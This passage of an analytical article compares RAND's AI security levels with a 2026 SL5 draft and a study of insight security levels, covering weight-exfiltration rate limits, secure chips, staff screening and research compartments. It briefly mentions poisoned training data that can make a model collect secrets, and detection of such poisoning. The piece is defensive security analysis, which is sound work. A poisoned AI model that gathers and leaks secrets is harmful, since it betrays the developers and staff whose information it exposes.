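The change in scope is more important. RAND's SL5 covers only the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues want their version to also protect the research and software behind a model and the data that goes into and out of it, and they include sabotage and loss of service as well as theft. A developer could meet RAND's SL5 but fail their version if someone had poisoned its training data.

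The SL5 draft is written for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a company is expected to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access, so the draft's SL5 network has no connection to the public. This avoids the hardest problem in RAND's benchmark, how to serve customers at SL5, but leaves it unsolved for a developer that wants to sell access to the same model.

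### Why buildings and chips come first

The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nobody can build a shielded data centre or design a new AI chip in six months, so version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Developers therefore have to pay for the slowest parts before they know whether they will need them, which makes it expensive to keep the option of switching.

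SL5 may also come too late. Its target date is 2028 or 2029, while Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If both dates hold, the models that most need SL5 could exist for a year before it is available.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control calls for double-door entrances at "organization-defined locations". The draft fills the blank with every way in or out of a Red Zone, its term for the hardened areas that hold protected information. The draft covers 43 controls in ten families and has a chapter on buildings. Ten of the 43 controls mostly refer developers to existing NIST guidance on supply chains.

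Organisations that already follow the catalogue can adopt the draft more easily because the draft uses it. The catalogue also gives auditors numbered items to check, which RAND deliberately did not try to provide. The table compares the draft with RAND's 2024 lists.

| Subject | RAND, 2024 | SL5 draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaving | 50 GB a month from the isolated network | A hardware limit on the area holding the weights, which the developer sets |
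| Isolation | A completely isolated network | A private network that may join several sites by encrypted links, with the weights in sealed-off areas inside it |
| Hardware for running models | A vault that cannot output the weights | AI chips that run only signed code |
| Premises | Equivalent to those for top-secret compartmented material | Selected US intelligence rules for such premises, certified by the company itself |
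| Repeat screening of staff | Every six months for people with access to the weights, from SL3 | Every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs, plus monitoring |

### Three requirements in detail

Thiergart and colleagues keep RAND's principle that hardware should restrict how fast data can leave, even if every other defence fails, but they drop RAND's fixed cap. Instead, the developer sets a limit for each *weight enclave*, the part of the network with direct access to the weights. The limit must be low enough that stealing a model of that size would take unacceptably long. This corrects RAND's cap, which was too loose for small models, but an auditor has nothing to check until the developer chooses a number. The draft lists the right thresholds as an open question.

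Suppose a developer wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take five years, and assumes that a thief could compress the model to 10 gigabytes, the most extreme case that Brown and colleagues' compression work suggests. The enclave could then release 2 gigabytes a year, or about 500 bits a second. At 17 bits per token, that is about 30 tokens a second, which is too slow for even one customer reading at 50 tokens a second.

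An output rate of 30 tokens a second might be enough for automated research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model could write high-level experiment plans for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. At that rate, it could send out nearly 2,600 plans a day, each 1,000 tokens long, but not all the code for the experiments as well. The researchers acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that developers would otherwise need different controls.

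Under the draft, which has no equivalent of RAND's sealed vault, chipmakers should build the protection into AI chips. A chip should be able to hide its memory from the computer it is attached to and encrypt whatever it sends to other chips. Data stays encrypted until it is inside the chip. Buyers have to put these features in their contracts before the manufacturer finalises the design, because nobody can add them afterwards.

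When the chips arrive, the buyer tests a sample to confirm, for instance, that the attached computer cannot read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are pass-or-fail, so this part of the draft is much easier to verify than RAND's vault. Testing a sample could still miss a backdoor in a few chips, so the draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, with methods such as X-rays.

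Researchers would notice the restrictions every day. All code has to be tested and signed before it runs in an enclave, and interactive programming is forbidden there. Researchers can experiment more freely on the wider SL5 network, but without direct access to the weights.

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. Staff complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for US security clearance applicants, and those in the most sensitive jobs also have interviews. Staff are screened again every 13 months, whereas RAND recommended every six months at the much lower SL3. The draft is not necessarily weaker overall, because it also includes monitoring between screenings and extra screening after certain events. But RAND's levels are cumulative, so a developer that wants to satisfy both documents would have to follow the six-month interval.

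Other measures are more specific than RAND's. Shielded racks for the protected models must cut the power of stray signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels). Someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. The company's own security chief or site manager certifies the building, and the draft includes a question about whether that provides meaningful assurance.

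### What the draft leaves open

One requirement is to hold all outside data in a separate area while software checks it for poisoned examples and other attacks on AI systems, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and ask developers to invest in research.

They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with two encryption devices in series. If no one can, any large transfer between sites would have to travel on physical media. The weights already face this restriction, because each enclave has to fit in one building and enclaves can't connect directly. A developer that trains one model across several data centres might have to carry updates between them by hand, perhaps once a day, or give up training across sites.

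Later revisions are meant to add most of the controls from existing high-security standards, and probably measures against misaligned AI, so the draft's omission of RAND's eight independent security layers does not necessarily mean they were rejected. The draft also questions how far staff monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of California and Illinois.

The draft names no developer that has committed to it. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's company is building mock SL5 data centres "in coordination with frontier AI labs". This shows interest, but helping with a prototype doesn't commit a lab to using the result. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, four months after the draft, still recommended nothing higher than SL4.

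### From weights to know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for know-how such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and ways of further training a model to follow instructions. Such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen training method can improve every later model, but only if the thief has enough chips, data and engineers to apply it.

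Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call RAND's original levels *weight security levels* (WSLs) and add five *insight security levels* (ISLs). The attackers match those in RAND's 2024 report, and the definitions are almost word for word the same.

| Level | A system that | Main additions for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | can likely stop amateurs (OC1) | Test versions of models kept off the public internet; software that detects intruders on important devices |
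| ISL2 | can likely stop most professional opportunists (OC2) | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | can likely stop criminal gangs and insiders (OC3) | Formal compartments with code names and access lists; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | can likely stop most standard state operations (OC4) | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; searches when staff leave secure areas |
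| ISL5 | could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority state operations (OC5) | Staff confined to one compartment; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

Each insight level (ISL) includes the measures of the matching weight level (WSL), partly because stolen weights can reveal how their developer made them. A company can therefore combine WSL4 with ISL2, but it can't have ISL4 with only WSL2.

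The list of attack vectors shows how the danger moves when the asset is knowledge:

| Category | Weights, 2024 | Know-how, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
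| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

Nontrivial access grows the most and now includes watching or listening from outside a building and hiding recorders inside it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also add looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model collect secrets. They cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers got sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts just by looking.

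The study describes its list as the 38 vectors from 2024 plus six new ones, but that can't be quite right, because the first four categories in the table have five fewer entries than in 2024. Password cracking, access to zero-days at scale and deliberate backdoors no longer have their own entries. This matters little in practice, since the insight levels include the defences for weights. The absence of the experts' feasibility scores is a more serious gap. The study refers readers to an appendix for them, but that appendix is about compartments, so nobody outside RAND can check which attackers the experts thought could use which vector.

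### Why output limits fail

An output limit protects model weights because they are so large. One theme in the expert discussions was that an insight may fit into a 30-minute call. At 150 words a minute, that is 4,500 words, or about 27 kilobytes of text. In RAND's example, a server releases 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take 285 years, but leaking a transcript of the call would take four minutes. Protecting the transcript for 285 years would require a limit of about 95 bytes a year, roughly one line of text.

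Even that would not help, because someone can memorize the secret and leave with it. Side-channel attacks also become more useful, because a machine's stray signals could leak a few lines of code even if they could never leak a whole model.

Central storage can only partly protect research methods. From SL2 upward, RAND wants weights kept only on servers, but researchers discuss methods in meetings, write them in shared documents and carry them on laptops to conferences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to centralise what they can, but doubt that complete isolation is feasible.

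Permitted interfaces are even harder to adapt, because a researcher can query a model without seeing its weights but usually can't improve a training method without learning what it is. The nearest equivalent is an ISL3 measure under which software assembles the sensitive parts of a program only when a job runs, then removes them or restricts access to them. This could let an engineer run a training method without having a complete copy, but the people who developed the method would still know it.

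### Compartments in place of limits

The main substitute is to divide the know-how so that few people have all of it. RAND gives the example of Dr Chen, a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data.

When an employee needs part of another team's recipe in a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and software flags it as the first transfer between those two compartments. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy contains a hidden mark so that the company can trace a leak. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. A security officer reviews the summary, and staff then bring it to her on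 a storage device.

Compartments limit how much a leak exposes, but they do not make a leak less likely. In the earlier example, an employer trusts each of 50 employees with 98 per cent confidence. Assuming that they act independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that someone leaks everything if all 50 know everything. If the company splits them into five compartments of ten, the chance that someone leaks something is still 64 per cent. But the chance of a leak from any one compartment is 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10), and the chance that all five leak is about one in 5,000.

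How much this helps depends on whether a thief needs several secrets or just one. If a single idea accounts for most of a company's lead, the relevant figure is 18 per cent, which is better than 64 per cent but hardly secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, and some of the most important insights are among the simplest to explain.

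Compartments also obstruct research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. The experts largely agreed that strong measures were necessary and had substantial drawbacks, but disagreed over whether the benefits outweighed them. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, so the panel was better qualified to judge the benefits than the harm to research. A company that put its best researchers in separate compartments might protect its current lead but miss the advances it needs to stay ahead.

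### A file, a data centre and an idea

Defining security by the attackers it can stop works best when the thing being protected is a file. A thief either has a usable copy of the weights or doesn't, and money, skill and time help overcome most of the obstacles to getting one. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a $10 million operation would succeed where a $1 million one would fail.

An SL5 claim for a data centre should specify the harms it covers as well as the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues write that the choice of building rules depends on whether a developer is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, uncontrolled AI and the loss of know-how. Two developers who expect the same OC5 operation could therefore need different buildings.

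The approach works least well for protecting ideas. The experts rated several ways of stealing know-how as feasible even for amateurs, including social engineering, using exposed passwords and going through former employees. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Ideas can also leak without an attack, as when a researcher says too much in a conference talk.

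The lowest insight level, ISL1, may not stop amateurs as intended. In RAND's scenario for that level, an attacker who tricks one employee into revealing a password can read every team's research. ISL2 would be a more convincing minimum, since its informal limits on sharing at least keep one stolen account from exposing everything.

The attacker's resources matter more at the higher levels. An amateur can't place a trained agent in a research team, and probably couldn't use a frontier training recipe except by selling it to someone who has the chips. But even at ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a state may get an agent hired, and rely on compartments to confine that agent to one area of research, so the operation would still steal something. For know-how, it would be more informative to define a level by how much one successful operation could take than by which operations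 would fail.
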